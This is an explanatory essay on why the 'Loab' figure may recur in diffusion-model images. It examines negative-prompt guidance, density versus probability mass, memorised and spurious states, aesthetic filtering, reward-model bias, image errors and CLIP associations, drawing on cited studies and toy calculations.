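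### Pushing pictures away from the typical

Song and Elgammal (2026), in *Creative Image Generation with Diffusion Models*, steered a generator toward less probable images to make it more creative. They used Kandinsky 2.1, which turns a prompt into a CLIP image embedding and then turns that embedding into a picture. For a subject such as "vehicle", they drew 5,000 image embeddings, reduced each from 768 numbers to 50 and fitted a many-dimensional bell curve to them. They then trained the word's embedding and a small set of additional network weights to produce image embeddings with a lower probability under that curve.

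They warn that this can lead to regions that "consistently yield unappealing or undesirable results". In one attempt to create unusual handbags, the program first reduced the probability by making the background unattractive. When they penalised that change, it produced an unattractive style instead. Only the third direction gave appealing new shapes and patterns.

Two safeguards normally kept the pictures on the subject. One kept the embedding close to the original prompt, and the other used a language model that accepts images to test whether the picture still showed the subject. Without them, people's ratings of generated aliens rose from 1 (boring) to about 4 (very interesting), then fell to 0 (no longer an alien). With only the second safeguard removed, one series of fruit pictures turned into a human figure decorated with small fruit motifs, which still passed the CLIP-based check.

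The results support the idea that low-probability regions can be reliably bad, but "consistently" here refers to repeated pictures from one trained word, not to different prompts producing the same kind of image. Song and Elgammal also found that different training seeds led to distinct regions. Probability under a bell curve falls in every direction from its centre, so nothing in the method favours a single endpoint. When they trained only an adjective such as "creative", the pictures tended to become vividly coloured, a shortcut that was the closest they came to a shared result. They also lowered probability by retraining parts of the model, whereas a negative prompt is subtracted during sampling.

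*VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* shows that negative prompts can make pictures more varied. It uses Stable Diffusion 3.5 with a guidance scale of 4.5. At each of 28 steps, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) labels the main content of the current estimate of the final image, for example as "cat". The program adds that label to the negative prompt, while the positive prompt, such as one for a new type of pet, stays the same.

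The evaluation used 100 pictures per method in each of four categories: pets, plants, garments and vehicles. GPT-4o judged whether each picture belonged to its category and whether it showed a recognisable type, such as a dog. The table gives averages over the four categories.

| Method | Effective number of different pictures out of 100 | Type not recognised | Still in the category |
|---|---|---|---|
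| Plain prompt | 3.2 | 6.5% | 100% |
| Prompt with the word "creative" | 3.1 | 23% | 93% |
| Fixed list of 28 common types as negatives | 5.1 | 10% | 83% |
| Negative list taken from another seed | 4.6 | 6.5% | 84% |
| Adaptive negatives, using Qwen2.5 | 5.5 | 40% | 92% |

The adaptive method did best on novelty, including in a study with 25 participants. Its pictures scored 4.6 out of 5 for novelty and 4.5 for staying in the category. Pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, when it was asked for something creative, scored 1.8 and 4.9.

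The fixed list is the more useful comparison for recurring figures, because it applied the same negatives to every seed. The effective number of different pictures rose by about 60 per cent, whereas it should have fallen if negative prompts generally led to one destination. Part of that increase may come from failures, since 17 per cent of the pictures no longer belonged to the category. The list also named the most common types, such as dogs and cats, so it pushed pictures away from the types they would otherwise have clustered around.

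These results are evidence against the idea that subtracting prompts always makes pictures converge. They are weaker evidence about using a negative weight alone, as Swanson did, because the positive prompt kept pulling every picture towards its category.

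## Does guidance lead to the densest part of the training data?

A popular explanation of Loab is that a model pushed away from a prompt falls into a "dense" region of its training data, such as faces. "Dense" can mean three things. The first is that the data contains many pictures of one kind, such as portraits, which gives that kind a large probability mass. This is the only meaning that has much to do with how common faces are. The second is that a single picture has a high probability density, meaning a high probability per unit of volume around it. The third is that one picture appears in the data hundreds of times.

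### Density and mass

When an image consists of thousands of numbers, the region where probability density is highest may contain very little of the probability mass. For example, if 10,000 numbers are drawn independently from N(0, 1), their joint density is highest at the centre, where every number is 0. At a distance r from the centre, the density is e^(−r²/2) times its peak, so at a distance of 100 it is about 10^(−2,171) times the peak.

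Yet almost every draw lies about 100 from the centre. The squared distance is the sum of 10,000 squared coordinates, each averaging 1, so it is about 10,000, with a standard deviation of 141. The distance is therefore about 100, with a standard deviation of 0.7, and more than 99 per cent of draws fall between 98 and 102.

A thin shell at distance 50 has about 10^1,629 times the density of an equally thin shell at 100. But the volume of a shell grows with the 9,999th power of its radius, so the inner shell has only 10^(−3,010) times the volume of the outer one. It therefore contains about 10^(−1,381) times as much probability mass.

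The starting noise of an image generator behaves the same way. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, it is a list of 16,384 such numbers, so it typically lies about 128 from the centre. The starting noise with the highest probability density is all zeros, but in practice no sampler draws it.

An accurate sampler reproduces the whole spread of the data rather than ending at a peak, even though the score points towards higher density. Suppose each clean data point is a single number drawn from N(0, 1). The noisy versions then follow N(0, 1) at every noise level, and the score at a value x is −x, which always points to 0. But DDIM with very small steps leaves the value unchanged, so a start of 1.7 ends at 1.7. Each step scales up the estimate of the clean value and scales down the predicted noise, and here the two changes cancel.

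### What the densest pictures look like

*Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) describes a sampler that does climb towards higher density. It works like an ordinary sampler until a chosen noise level, then takes the steps of a sampler that normally adds fresh noise, but leaves that noise out. In the example above, this would draw the value towards 0.

The method finds the exact peak only when the data follow a bell curve, so the researchers checked it by estimating the density of its results. Using a model trained on CIFAR-10, they compared each result with 512 ordinary samples generated from the same noisy image. None of the samples had a higher estimated density than the method's result at any noise level they tried.

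The high-density images were poor. When the sampler began to move toward higher density early, while the image was mostly noise, it produced blank images. Starting at a moderate noise level gave cartoon-like drawings, even though the training datasets contained no cartoons, and starting late gave blurry photographs.

Each value in the table is the negative logarithm of the density, averaged over 192 pictures and measured in bits per number in the image. Lower values mean higher density.

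| Training collection | Ordinary samples | Densest samples |
|---|---|---|
| Faces (FFHQ), 256 by 256 pixels | 1.01 | −4.01 |
| Churches, 256 by 256 pixels | 0.77 | −1.15 |
| ImageNet, 64 by 64 pixels | 3.16 | −2.74 |

A face picture of this size has 196,608 numbers, so a difference of 5.02 bits per number makes the densest pictures roughly 2^987,000 times as dense as ordinary ones. That model learned only from photographs of faces, so faces had all the probability mass, but ordinary faces were still far below the highest density.

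The densest pictures lack detail. Karczewski and colleagues blurred 192 real faces at six strengths and found that blurring always raised the estimated density, and more blur raised it further. Across all 1,344 sharp and blurred versions, the density estimate had a 97 per cent correlation with the size of the picture's PNG file, which is smaller for simpler images. Because blurring both shrinks the file and raises the estimated density, this correlation is weaker evidence about differences between sharp photographs.

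They also tried Stable Diffusion 2.1, which works on latents. The dense pictures again looked like cartoons or were blurry, but this was a comparison by eye. The test matters because density depends on the numbers used to represent a picture. Changing from pixels to another representation stretches some regions and squeezes others, which can change the ranking of pictures by density. It doesn't change the total probability mass of a set such as "all portraits".

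If guidance led to the points of highest density, Loab should have been a blank image, a flat drawing or a blur, but it looks like a photograph. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* was partly a reply to an earlier argument that guidance works by keeping samples out of low-density regions. Its results suggest that ordinary samplers also stay out of the highest-density regions.

### How common are people and horror?

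The claim about faces makes more sense as a claim about mass, and testing that requires counting pictures. Open image generators learned largely from LAION collections, which pair pictures from the web with their accompanying text. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) ran an object detector, YOLO11, on the 375.7 million pictures they recovered from one of these collections. After dropping any detection less than 30 pixels wide or high, they had 199.9 million people in 107.5 million pictures, or 28.6 per cent of those recovered.

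They had set the detector to miss as few people as possible, even though this caused some false alarms. A human annotator checked 200 pictures and found that 10 per cent had a box around something that wasn't a person, and 7.5 per cent had at least one person without a box. The true share could therefore differ from 28.6 per cent by a few points.

The count also covers much more than portraits, since most of the detected people fill less than a tenth of the picture. Girrbach and colleagues cite an earlier project that detected 50 million faces in the same collection, about one for every eight pictures, including small faces in crowds and street scenes. Training data like this contains an enormous number of faces, but most of the pictures show something else.

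Violence and horror are harder to count. *LAION-5B* (2022), which introduced a later and larger collection, describes a classifier that tags unsafe pictures so that users can remove them, but the tag is too general to show how many pictures are frightening. The closest count is in *No Safe Dose* (2026), for which Friedrich, Helff and colleagues examined 7.94 million pictures. Image generators made those pictures, so the result doesn't carry over to LAION.

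One safety classifier, LlavaGuard, flagged 1.2 per cent of the pictures. When the same group discarded every picture that any of four classifiers flagged, they lost 14.7 per cent. The amount of "unsafe" material depends heavily on which classifiers are used. LlavaGuard's nine categories include violence, self-harm, animal cruelty, nudity and weapons. Weapons made up 37.5 per cent of the pictures it flagged. A picture of a sad woman with a red face would probably not count as unsafe.

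Friedrich and colleagues then trained the same model on versions of the collection with different shares of unsafe pictures. They gave each trained model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them written to provoke unsafe output.

| Unsafe pictures in training | Unsafe pictures in output |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

More unsafe training pictures led to more unsafe output, but with diminishing effect. Much of the unsafe output remained even when LlavaGuard had flagged nothing in the training data. With harmless prompts, about 1 per cent of the generated pictures were unsafe regardless of the training data. Weapons were the most frequent unsafe category but did not have the largest effect. They accounted for only 0.8 of the 4.1 percentage points that the unsafe 1.2 per cent of the original training data added to the rate of unsafe output.

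A gruesome picture is poor evidence that a model was trained on many gruesome pictures, since a model can assemble one from harmless parts. The experiment didn't include negative weights, so it can't show how often they lead to gruesome ones.

### Duplicated pictures as attractors

A picture that appears many times in the training data can attract samples from very different starting noise. If the collection in the day-and-night example contains 100 copies of +1 for every −1, then at 99 per cent noise every value above about −23 gives an estimate closer to +1. In practice, that includes every value that will occur during sampling. The dividing line moves to −0.51 at 20 per cent noise and −0.09 at 4 per cent, so the region that leads to the duplicated image narrows as the noise decreases.

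Even 100 copies of a picture would make up less than one in a million of the pictures in Stable Diffusion's training set, which *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) puts at 160 million. An empty prompt would hardly ever produce that picture, but its own caption can, because the copies may account for most of the pictures with that caption.

They tested this on the 350,000 most duplicated pictures they could identify, generating 500 images from the caption of each. If at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, they treated the result as a likely copy and compared it with the training data. Out of 175 million generated images, they recovered 94 training pictures by a strict measure of pixel distance, and found 13 more by eye. (The paper gives a total of 109, although these figures add up to 107.)

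Most of the recovered pictures had at least 100 copies, but the search had favoured heavily duplicated ones. Of the recovered pictures, 58 per cent were photographs with a recognisable person as the main subject. A memorised face is therefore a real possibility, but even among heavily duplicated pictures, only about one in 3,700 met the strict measure. The rate also depends on the model. Google's larger Imagen reproduced 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated training pictures.

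Guidance strengthens the effect. In *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization*, Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) define an attractor as a picture that guided sampling nearly always ends close to, whatever the starting noise. Its attraction basin is the set of noisy images from which guidance leads to it. To find the edge of a basin, they began sampling with the empty prompt and switched guidance on later. In one case, switching it on at level 779 out of 1,000 produced the memorised picture, but waiting one more step, until level 759, produced a new one.

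Inside the basin, the predictions with and without the prompt differ unusually strongly, but the difference drops sharply when the sample leaves. For ordinary prompts, the difference stays small and nearly constant. Koulischer and colleagues argue that constant guidance encourages both copying and stereotyped results. In a small demonstration, their adaptive scale stayed lower for memorised prompts, such as Van Gogh's "The starry night", than for difficult ones.

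Jain and colleagues also tried sign-flipped guidance, which they call opposite guidance. They applied it to the memorised prompt until the sample left the basin, then switched to ordinary positive guidance. They tested 500 prompts for which Stable Diffusion 1.4 was already known to reproduce training images, and scored the results with a copy detector, where a score above 0.5 suggests copying. The average score fell from 0.55 to 0.26, but the highest-scoring 5 per cent still scored about 0.87 or more, so some outputs were still copies.

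This suggests that a negative weight moves sampling away from the picture memorised for the negated prompt. It doesn't show where sampling would end without the switch to positive guidance, which is the case relevant to Loab.

In principle, a negative weight could lead to a picture memorised under a different caption. A picture that always has the same caption fits nearly every other prompt badly, and a negative weight pushes towards pictures that fit the negated prompt badly. For example, consider a picture with 100 copies among 160 million training images, and a push with a strength of 6.5. If the negated prompt fits that picture about nine times worse than it fits everything else, the picture gets half of the probability in the sign-flipped target. Other badly fitting pictures would reduce that share, and none of these experiments tested whether a negative weight leads to memorised pictures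 in this way.

### Repeated pictures with no original

A recurring picture need not be a copy of any training image. *Memorization to Generalization* (Pham, Raya and colleagues, 2025) compares diffusion models with associative memories, networks that store patterns as low points in an energy landscape and retrieve one by moving downhill. When such a network stores too many patterns, it also forms low points that match none of them, which physicists call spurious states.

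A simple version of the day-and-night example has only two training images, with 0 halfway between them. When noise makes up more than half of the variance, the noisy data have a single peak at 0. With exact scores, this peak splits in two as the noise decreases. A network that can't learn every such split may be left with a stable image that isn't in the training data.

Pham and colleagues trained models on collections of increasing size and sorted the results by looking for duplicates.

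| Kind of result | Repeats in the model's output | Appears in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised | Yes | Yes |
| Spurious | Yes | No |
| Generalised | No | No |

Models trained on small collections produced mostly memorised pictures, and those trained on large collections produced mostly generalised ones. Spurious pictures were most common at sizes in between. One was a shirt with a single sleeve, from a model trained on shirts with two sleeves and shirts with none. The model produced the same shirt from different starting noise. Memorised pictures had the widest basins, spurious ones had somewhat narrower basins, and generalised ones had almost none.

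There is much less evidence for large models. In *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, Pham (2026) shows a few memorised and possibly spurious candidates from Stable Diffusion, and both kinds recurred from four different starts. Swanson also got four pictures from her logo prompt, but Pham's candidates were whole scenes made with positive prompts, and the possibly spurious one looked like a training picture with the rug and curtains changed.

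To show that a model memorised a recurring figure, a researcher would need to find the figure in the training data. A copy detector could narrow the search, though it reports false matches when a real and a generated picture have similar captions. The researcher should also generate hundreds of pictures, because four are too few to show how wide a basin is, and look for near-identical poses and backgrounds as well as a similar face. If the figure kept appearing but the training data contained no match, a spurious state would be a more likely explanation.

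For Loab, the first step is impossible without the model's name. One of her first four pictures looked like an album cover, so the model probably wasn't reproducing the same photograph each time. It might still have learned one woman's face from many different photographs, which a search for duplicate pictures would miss.

### Frequency against the push

The sign-flipped target for a lone negative weight contains the unconditional density p(x) only to the first power, the same as without guidance, so it adds no extra pull toward dense images. In a formula such as 7.5U − 6.5N, the first term contributes p(x) to the power 7.5, but the density for the unwanted prompt also contains p(x), so subtracting its prediction cancels 6.5 of those powers. Everything that the push adds comes from how badly an image fits the negated prompt.

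If about 29 per cent of the training pictures contain people, an accurate model with an empty prompt should include people about that often. Guidance away from a prompt c then multiplies each kind of picture's share by p(c | kind)^(−η), where η is the strength of the guidance. If one kind is ten times as common as another, it loses that lead at a strength of 1 only if the negated prompt fits it at least ten times better than the other. At a strength of 6.5, a fit 1.43 times better is enough.

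A strong push can therefore outweigh how common a kind of picture is in the training data. Guidance favours faces only if they fit the negated prompt worse than most other kinds of picture do, however many faces the data contain. That is plausible for a prompt about a skyline logo but wouldn't be true for "Brando". In the last steps, when the predictions with and without the prompt nearly agree, ordinary denoising pulls the unfinished image towards something the model can render, whether or not the training data included that picture.

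## Why a face, and why a disturbing one?

Swanson first negated the actor Brando's name and got a lettered logo, then negated a description of the logo and got a woman. She told Waite that the first prompt had completely left the region of humans and faces. The arithmetic of a negative weight gives some reason to expect the second prompt to bring back a person, though not Brando in particular.

### From a person to a logo and back

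In the earlier example with three kinds of picture, negating a person made logos the most likely result, which is the first half of the alternation. For the second half, we keep the same collection and make "skyline logo" the unwanted prompt, c. The probabilities are again invented.

| Kind | Share | p(c \| kind) | Exact avoidance, λ = 1 | Sign-flipped, η = 1 | Sign-flipped, η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
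| Portraits | 40% | 0.0001 | 40.1% | 90.5% | 99.9% |
| Landscapes | 40% | 0.001 | 40.1% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| Logos | 20% | 0.01 | 19.8% | 0.5% | 0.00005% |

At η = 1, the weights are 4,000 for portraits, 400 for landscapes and 20 for logos. If portraits and lettered graphics rarely share captions, each matches the other's captions very badly, and a strong push away from one can lead to the other.

The word "skyline" matters too. With "logo" alone, landscapes might fit the prompt as badly as portraits, and the results would then split evenly between the two. Swanson's prompt described both lettering and scenery, and portraits are an obvious kind of picture that fits neither.

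Photographs of soup or cats also fit "skyline logo" badly, though, and the push doesn't change the relative proportions of kinds that fit equally badly. About 29 per cent of the pictures in one LAION collection contain people. If another 29 per cent contained no people but fit the prompt just as badly, half of the results would show a person, and all four pictures in a set of four would do so only about 6 per cent of the time. Four people in a row would be unsurprising only if people fit the prompt even worse than soup and cats do, which is possible but hasn't been measured.

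The formula also explains why the second prompt didn't lead back to Brando. The sign-flipped target depends on the training distribution and the prompt in use, not on the prompt that produced the logo. If photographs of Brando fit the logo prompt as badly as other portraits do, they make up the same tiny share of portraits in the target as in the training data. The same is true of any other individual, so the formula predicts that a person will appear but not which one.

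The picture that gave Loab her name fits this account poorly, because it looked like an album cover with lettering on it, and the push should have removed lettering. Captions for album covers may seldom contain the word "logo", so the picture doesn't refute the account, but it shows that portraits and lettering can appear together.

A fairer test than Swanson's two prompts would use an open model to negate several hundred descriptions of logos, people and unrelated things such as bowls of soup, then use automatic detectors to count how often people and lettering appear in the images. If negating descriptions of soup produced people as often as negating descriptions of logos did, we could explain the alternation without assuming a special relation between portraits and logos.

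### Training on pictures that people like

Read's explanation for the unpleasantness was that a model built to make pleasing images has unpleasant ones farthest away. Developers do favour pleasing pictures, and the best-documented case is Stable Diffusion. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes small models that predict how people would answer "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" Schuhmann used them to score the 2.37 billion LAION-5B pictures with English captions. About a quarter, 600 million, scored 5 or higher, and Stable Diffusion's developers trained its first version on them.

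CompVis, the research group that developed Stable Diffusion, lists 431,000 training steps on pictures that weren't selected by score, followed by 515,000 on higher-scoring pictures. Version 1.4 was then trained for another 225,000 steps on pictures that scored at least 5, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion*. Nearly two-thirds of its training steps therefore used pictures that people were predicted to like.

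*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) investigated whose preferences the predictor reflects. About 60 per cent of the predictor's training pictures came from an English-language photography contest, 34 per cent were AI-generated pictures rated by enthusiasts, and 6 per cent were logos and other pictures rated by 18 volunteers. Contest voters compare photographs within a theme, and entries on themes such as fear tend to get lower scores. The predictor's training ignored the themes, so the predictor may have learned to give a good photograph a low score because it is frightening.

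The scores also tend to be higher for pictures of people. Taylor and colleagues sampled 97 pictures from three collections. Of the 30 that scored between 5.5 and 6.5, 20 showed people, while half of the 40 that scored below 5.5 showed inanimate objects. They also analysed a much larger set of captions and found that, of all the identity terms they tested, the word for a woman was most strongly associated with scores of 6.5 or more. Selecting training images by score probably gave Stable Diffusion a larger share of portraits, and of women, although 6.5 is a far stricter limit than the 5 used in its training. This is better evidence for why a face might appear than for why it would be disturbing.

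A limit of 5 was also fairly mild. The median painting by Salvador Dalí scored 5.17 and the median Picasso 5.51, so more than half of each artist's paintings in the test would have passed.

The larger difficulty with Read's explanation is in the arithmetic. Suppose the filter keeps image x with probability k(x), so the training density becomes proportional to k(x) p(x). The score depends only on the picture, not on its caption, so p(c | x) stays the same for every picture that passes. The sign-flipped target is then:

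p_flip(x) ∝ k(x) p(x) / p(c | x)^η

If the filter removes nine out of ten unpleasant pictures, they become ten times rarer relative to the others, both with an empty prompt and with a negative weight of any strength. With exact predictions, filtering the training data therefore makes unpleasant results less likely. A negative weight shifts results toward unpleasant pictures only if the prompt itself fits pleasant pictures better, as "beautiful" would.

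Version 1.4 also blanked captions only in those last 225,000 steps, so most of its training on the empty prompt used well-liked pictures. If its unconditional prediction is closer to such pictures than its prompted predictions are, a negative weight would push the result further towards them and make it more pleasing.

### Tuning for approval after training

Many developers now also adjust a finished generator to earn higher scores from a reward model, a network trained to predict which pictures people prefer. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested whether reward models accept negative emotions when the prompt requests them. They generated happy faces and edited each one to show anger, fear or sadness, trying to leave everything else unchanged. They then checked whether each model gave the edited face a higher score than the happy one for a prompt describing the negative emotion,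 a test that random guessing would pass half of the time.

| Model | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, which only matches text to images | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

HPSv3 usually gave the happy face a higher score even when the prompt described an angry one. BLIP did well on the same pictures, so they weren't too ambiguous.

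The bias carries over to generators. Guo and colleagues wrote 30 neutral prompts, added an emotion to each, and used BLIP to score how well the resulting faces showed it. Flux Dev, an open model, scored 0.51 for anger, 0.48 for sadness and 0.50 for happiness. DanceFlux, a version tuned heavily for general appeal, scored 0.27, 0.36 and 0.61. They note that an earlier study by Mehta and Buntain found the opposite, that generators tended to produce negative emotions, so the bias is a property of particular models.

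Tuning of this kind could make Read's explanation work if the tuning changed the predictions made with a prompt but not those made without one. The difference N − U would then contain a push towards pleasing pictures whatever the prompt, and a negative weight would reverse it. If tuning made a pleasing picture twice as likely under every prompt, the sign-flipped target would favour unpleasing ones by an extra factor of 2 at η = 1 and about 90 at η = 6.5. If tuning changed both predictions equally, the push would cancel out, as it does with filtering.

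Both kinds of evidence are more recent than Loab. Schuhmann announced his collections on 16 August 2022, four months after Swanson made the first Loab pictures, and the reward models in the table date from 2023 or later. The developers of the generator Swanson used could have filtered or tuned it in some other way, but outsiders can't tell.

Comparing early and late versions of Stable Diffusion 1 would directly test whether aesthetic selection makes the figures disturbing, because version 1.1's training images weren't selected by aesthetic score. Version 1.1 would first need some further training with blank captions on its original data, since its empty prompt is otherwise a poor baseline. A researcher could then give both versions the same negative weights and ask people who don't know which version made each image to rate how unpleasant it is. If the results were equally unpleasant, aesthetic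 selection wouldn't be the cause.

### Damaged pictures and damaged faces

The figures could also look disturbing because of image errors. High guidance scales distort colours and structure, and viewers may tolerate a misshapen hill more easily than a misshapen eye.

A negative weight used alone can magnify errors considerably. At η = 6.5, the guided prediction is 7.5U − 6.5N. If the errors in U and N were equally large but unrelated, the combined error would be about ten times as large as either (the square root of 7.5² + 6.5² is 9.9). If the errors were identical, they would mostly cancel, leaving a combined error the same size as either one. The same network makes both predictions from the same noisy image, so the actual magnification is probably between these extremes.

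Diffusion models also make structural errors without guidance. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 50,000 numbers drawn from three narrow bell curves centred on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. When they generated 100 million numbers with the model, a few fell in the gaps between the curves, for example near 1.5, which is ten standard deviations from the closest centre. They call this mode interpolation because the model blends neighbouring modes, or clusters of data, into something the data never contained.

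The day-and-night example shows how this can happen. At 1 per cent noise, the exact estimate of the finished image jumps from −0.76 to +0.76 as the noisy value moves from −0.01 to +0.01. A neural network tends to learn a smoother curve, so near the jump its estimate can stay between the two real images until sampling ends.

When Aithal and colleagues replaced the network's score with the exact one, the in-between numbers disappeared, which supports this explanation. More training data, wider gaps and more sampling steps all made them rarer. On a two-dimensional grid of 25 bell curves, the model blended only nearest neighbours, so mode interpolation wouldn't lead directly from a logo to a face.

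They found similar errors in pictures. Each image in one training set contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, but about 5 per cent of the generated images repeated a shape. Another training set contained 5,000 photographs of hands against a white background. Of 130 generated hands that they labelled, 88 had five fingers and 40 had extra or missing ones. The hands in the photographs were large and fully visible, so hidden fingers can't explain these errors. But the case that mode interpolation caused the extra fingers rests partly on an analogy with the repeated shapes. For the shapes, a plot of the network's internal values did show the faulty images lying between two valid groups.

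The equivalent in a portrait would be eyes that belong to slightly different faces, or a mouth set a little too low. Psychologists have studied reactions to such errors as part of the uncanny valley, Masahiro Mori's 1970 proposal that a nearly human figure can seem cold and eerie. In *Creepy cats and strange high houses*, Diel and MacDorman (2021) had 136 participants rate the eeriness and coldness of ten classes of stimuli, including faces, cats and houses. They then compared the nine significant effects with the predictions of nine types of theory.

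Configural processing is the idea that people recognise familiar things by the arrangement of their parts and react badly when that arrangement is slightly off. It predicted eight of the nine effects, as did an extended version of atypicality, in which unusual features are worse the more human a thing looks. Threat avoidance, which explains eeriness as a response to signs of danger or disease, predicted seven. These results are close, and they don't measure how strong the eeriness was. The experiment also suggests that the reaction isn't exclusive to human faces.

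Other work gives reasons why faces might still be the worst case. *A review of level-1 visual perspective-taking* cites the Thatcher illusion, in which turning the eyes and mouth upside down within a face makes it look grotesque. *Familiarity, orientation, and realism increase face uncanniness by sensitizing to facial distortions* concludes that people are more sensitive to distortion in faces that are familiar, upright and realistic. *The deviation-from-familiarity effect* extends this to expertise, which also makes deviating examples more uncanny. Nearly everyone has far more practice with faces than with particular hills, so the same amount of damage should be more disturbing in a portrait than in a landscape.

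Viewers can even see a face where there is none, an effect called pareidolia. Researchers disagree about whether it comes from actively interpreting something ambiguous or from a reflex that detects faces too readily. *A behavioral advantage for the face pareidolia illusion in peripheral vision* reports an advantage away from the centre of vision and argues that this favours the reflex, because active interpretation should need a direct look.

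*The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings* (Cerrahoğlu, Jacques and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier studies generally found similar brain responses to face-like objects and real faces. Expectation may also matter. In the task from *No common factor for illusory percepts*, people look for faces in one round and letters in another, and both rounds include the same pure-noise images.

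The first Loab pictures plainly show a woman, so pareidolia isn't needed to explain why people see one. It is more relevant to later, more abstract pictures, where someone already looking for her might see her in a few dark patches.

Damage also poorly explains those first pictures, which mostly looked normal. Smithsonian Magazine's *Who Is the Woman Haunting A.I.-Generated Art?* (2022) quotes Swanson's view that Loab looks like an average person who is very sad. Damage can make a face eerie, but it doesn't explain a sad expression well, because that is a normal arrangement of features. Damage is also a poor explanation for gore, which shows a recognisable subject.

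Strong guidance increases saturation, which could conceivably have reddened Loab's cheeks, but excess saturation should affect the whole picture. Comparing her cheeks with the walls and clothing around her in the published images would test this. If only the cheeks are unusually red, the model drew them that way, and oversaturation alone doesn't explain their colour.

A researcher could test the wider explanation by generating portraits and landscapes at several negative-prompt strengths and having people rate how eerie they are. If the explanation is right, eeriness should rise with measurable damage to the image, and rise faster for portraits than for landscapes. If undamaged portraits were just as eerie as damaged ones, something about their subject would have to be responsible.

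### Distress, injury and horror

Swanson's explanation, in the thread that Waite quotes, is that something about the woman is "adjacent to extremely gory and macabre imagery" in what the model had learned. That would mean pictures of distressed or inflamed faces have embeddings close to those of pictures of injury and horror films.

Captions could produce that arrangement, because CLIP places pictures near the words that accompany them. If people often describe reddened skin in the language of injury, CLIP will place pictures of reddened skin closer to pictures of blood. Batycka (2022) gives an accidental example in Artnet, describing Loab as having "sunken eyes and bloody cheeks". Swanson had described the defined triangles on her cheeks as rosacea, with a question mark. The article appeared after Loab did, so it can't be the source of the link in her case, but it shows how such a link could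 form.

Researchers sometimes make a similar association. Guo and colleagues complain that much safety research has labelled pictures as "self-harm" or "violence" purely because they contain negative emotions. Researchers use those labels to test or filter generators, and the labels may not resemble the captions that generators learn from. Films may also be a source of the association. The Establishment's *What's So Scary About Disability?* (2018) argues that horror movies still present disability as frightening. If so, their stills and posters would pair unusual faces with the vocabulary of horror. The article is one writer's opinion and doesn't count pictures or captions.

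This explanation fits the order of events better than the others do. It is consistent with the first pictures being only sad and the gore appearing later, once Swanson had begun mixing them with other images. But it doesn't explain why the logo prompt produced a distressed face in the first place.

The association is fairly easy to measure, because the pictures and several versions of CLIP are public. A researcher could compare the embeddings of the Loab pictures with those of captions such as "horror film still" and "injured woman", then do the same for ordinary portraits of women of similar age. To separate the effects of expression and skin, the researcher could edit one set of the pictures to have normal skin but keep the sad expression, and another to have a calm expression but keep the red cheeks. If neither the originals nor the edited versions were closer to those captions than ordinary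 portraits are, this explanation would fail for CLIP, though another model's encoder might behave differently.

Some people objected to describing Loab as a horror figure at all. According to Rolling Stone, as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, one critic accused Swanson of "stigmatizing disability", and another said that linking this face with horror reflects how our culture treats people it considers less attractive. Swanson agreed that people were "right to be critical of the A.I." and said that it had clearly made an association it shouldn't have. She has attributed that association to social bias in the data. She also objected to people mocking Loab's appearance in the first pictures, and said this was not the point at all.

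Her reply is reasonable if the model linked reddened skin with gore, since a generator can learn such a link only from its data and training. Without access to her model, though, the link is a guess. The gore might have come from the woman's expression or from the pictures Swanson mixed with hers. The reply also doesn't answer the part of the objection about people, because journalists chose words such as "bloody cheeks" themselves, and a fault in the model doesn't explain that choice.

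Theories of the uncanny valley offer two possible explanations. Configural processing gives no particular reason to find red patches eerie, because they leave the arrangement of a face intact. Threat avoidance does give a reason, if people read the redness as disease. But *Familiarity, orientation, and realism* argues that slight deviations aren't necessarily signs of disease, and that threat theories struggle to explain why a slightly distorted familiar face looks uncanny. If viewers find Loab's skin frightening, they may have learned to do so from the same culture the captions came from.

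### What people pass on

Frightening pictures may also seem more typical of the model's output than they are because people prefer to keep and share them. Read illustrated his article with images he said were "curated for maximal Loabness", and Smithsonian Magazine repeats CNET's observation that nobody knows whether Swanson also generated less unsettling images of Loab. This explanation is compatible with each of the others.

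Selective sharing would be a poor explanation for the horror if the pictures were still disturbing when nobody chose them. To test this, a researcher could fix the seeds and prompts in advance, keep every result, and have people who don't know the story of Loab rate them all. If the share of disturbing pictures was no higher than with an empty prompt, selective sharing would explain much of the horror in that model. If it was clearly higher, the researcher would still need to separate the effects of tuning, damage and association.

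## Why does the figure survive when its image is used as a prompt?

Swanson found Loab by using a negative weight, but she made most of the later pictures by giving the generator images to combine. In her thread she claimed to have at least a thousand pictures with some trace of the woman. The push away from a logo might explain the first four pictures, but it doesn't explain those made from images alone. To explain those, we need to know how much of an input picture reaches the output, and how much is left when the output becomes the next input.

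### From a picture to an embedding and back

An image prompt is a picture given to the model in place of text or alongside it. Typically, an image encoder turns the picture into an embedding, which the diffusion model uses as it would a text embedding. Sampling still starts from fresh noise, so the model generates a new picture rather than editing the original.

Two well-documented systems work this way, though there is no evidence that either produced the first Loab pictures. One is DALL-E 2, which OpenAI presented in April 2022. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes a diffusion model trained to draw pictures from CLIP image embeddings. Given a surreal painting with a clock, the model draws other surreal paintings with clocks. The new versions share what the embedding records and differ in the details it leaves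 out.

They also redrew pictures from shortened embeddings to see what the embeddings encode. A short version of one embedding produced food and perhaps a container, and a longer version produced tomatoes and a bottle. Broad content therefore survives a loss of information that removes the details.

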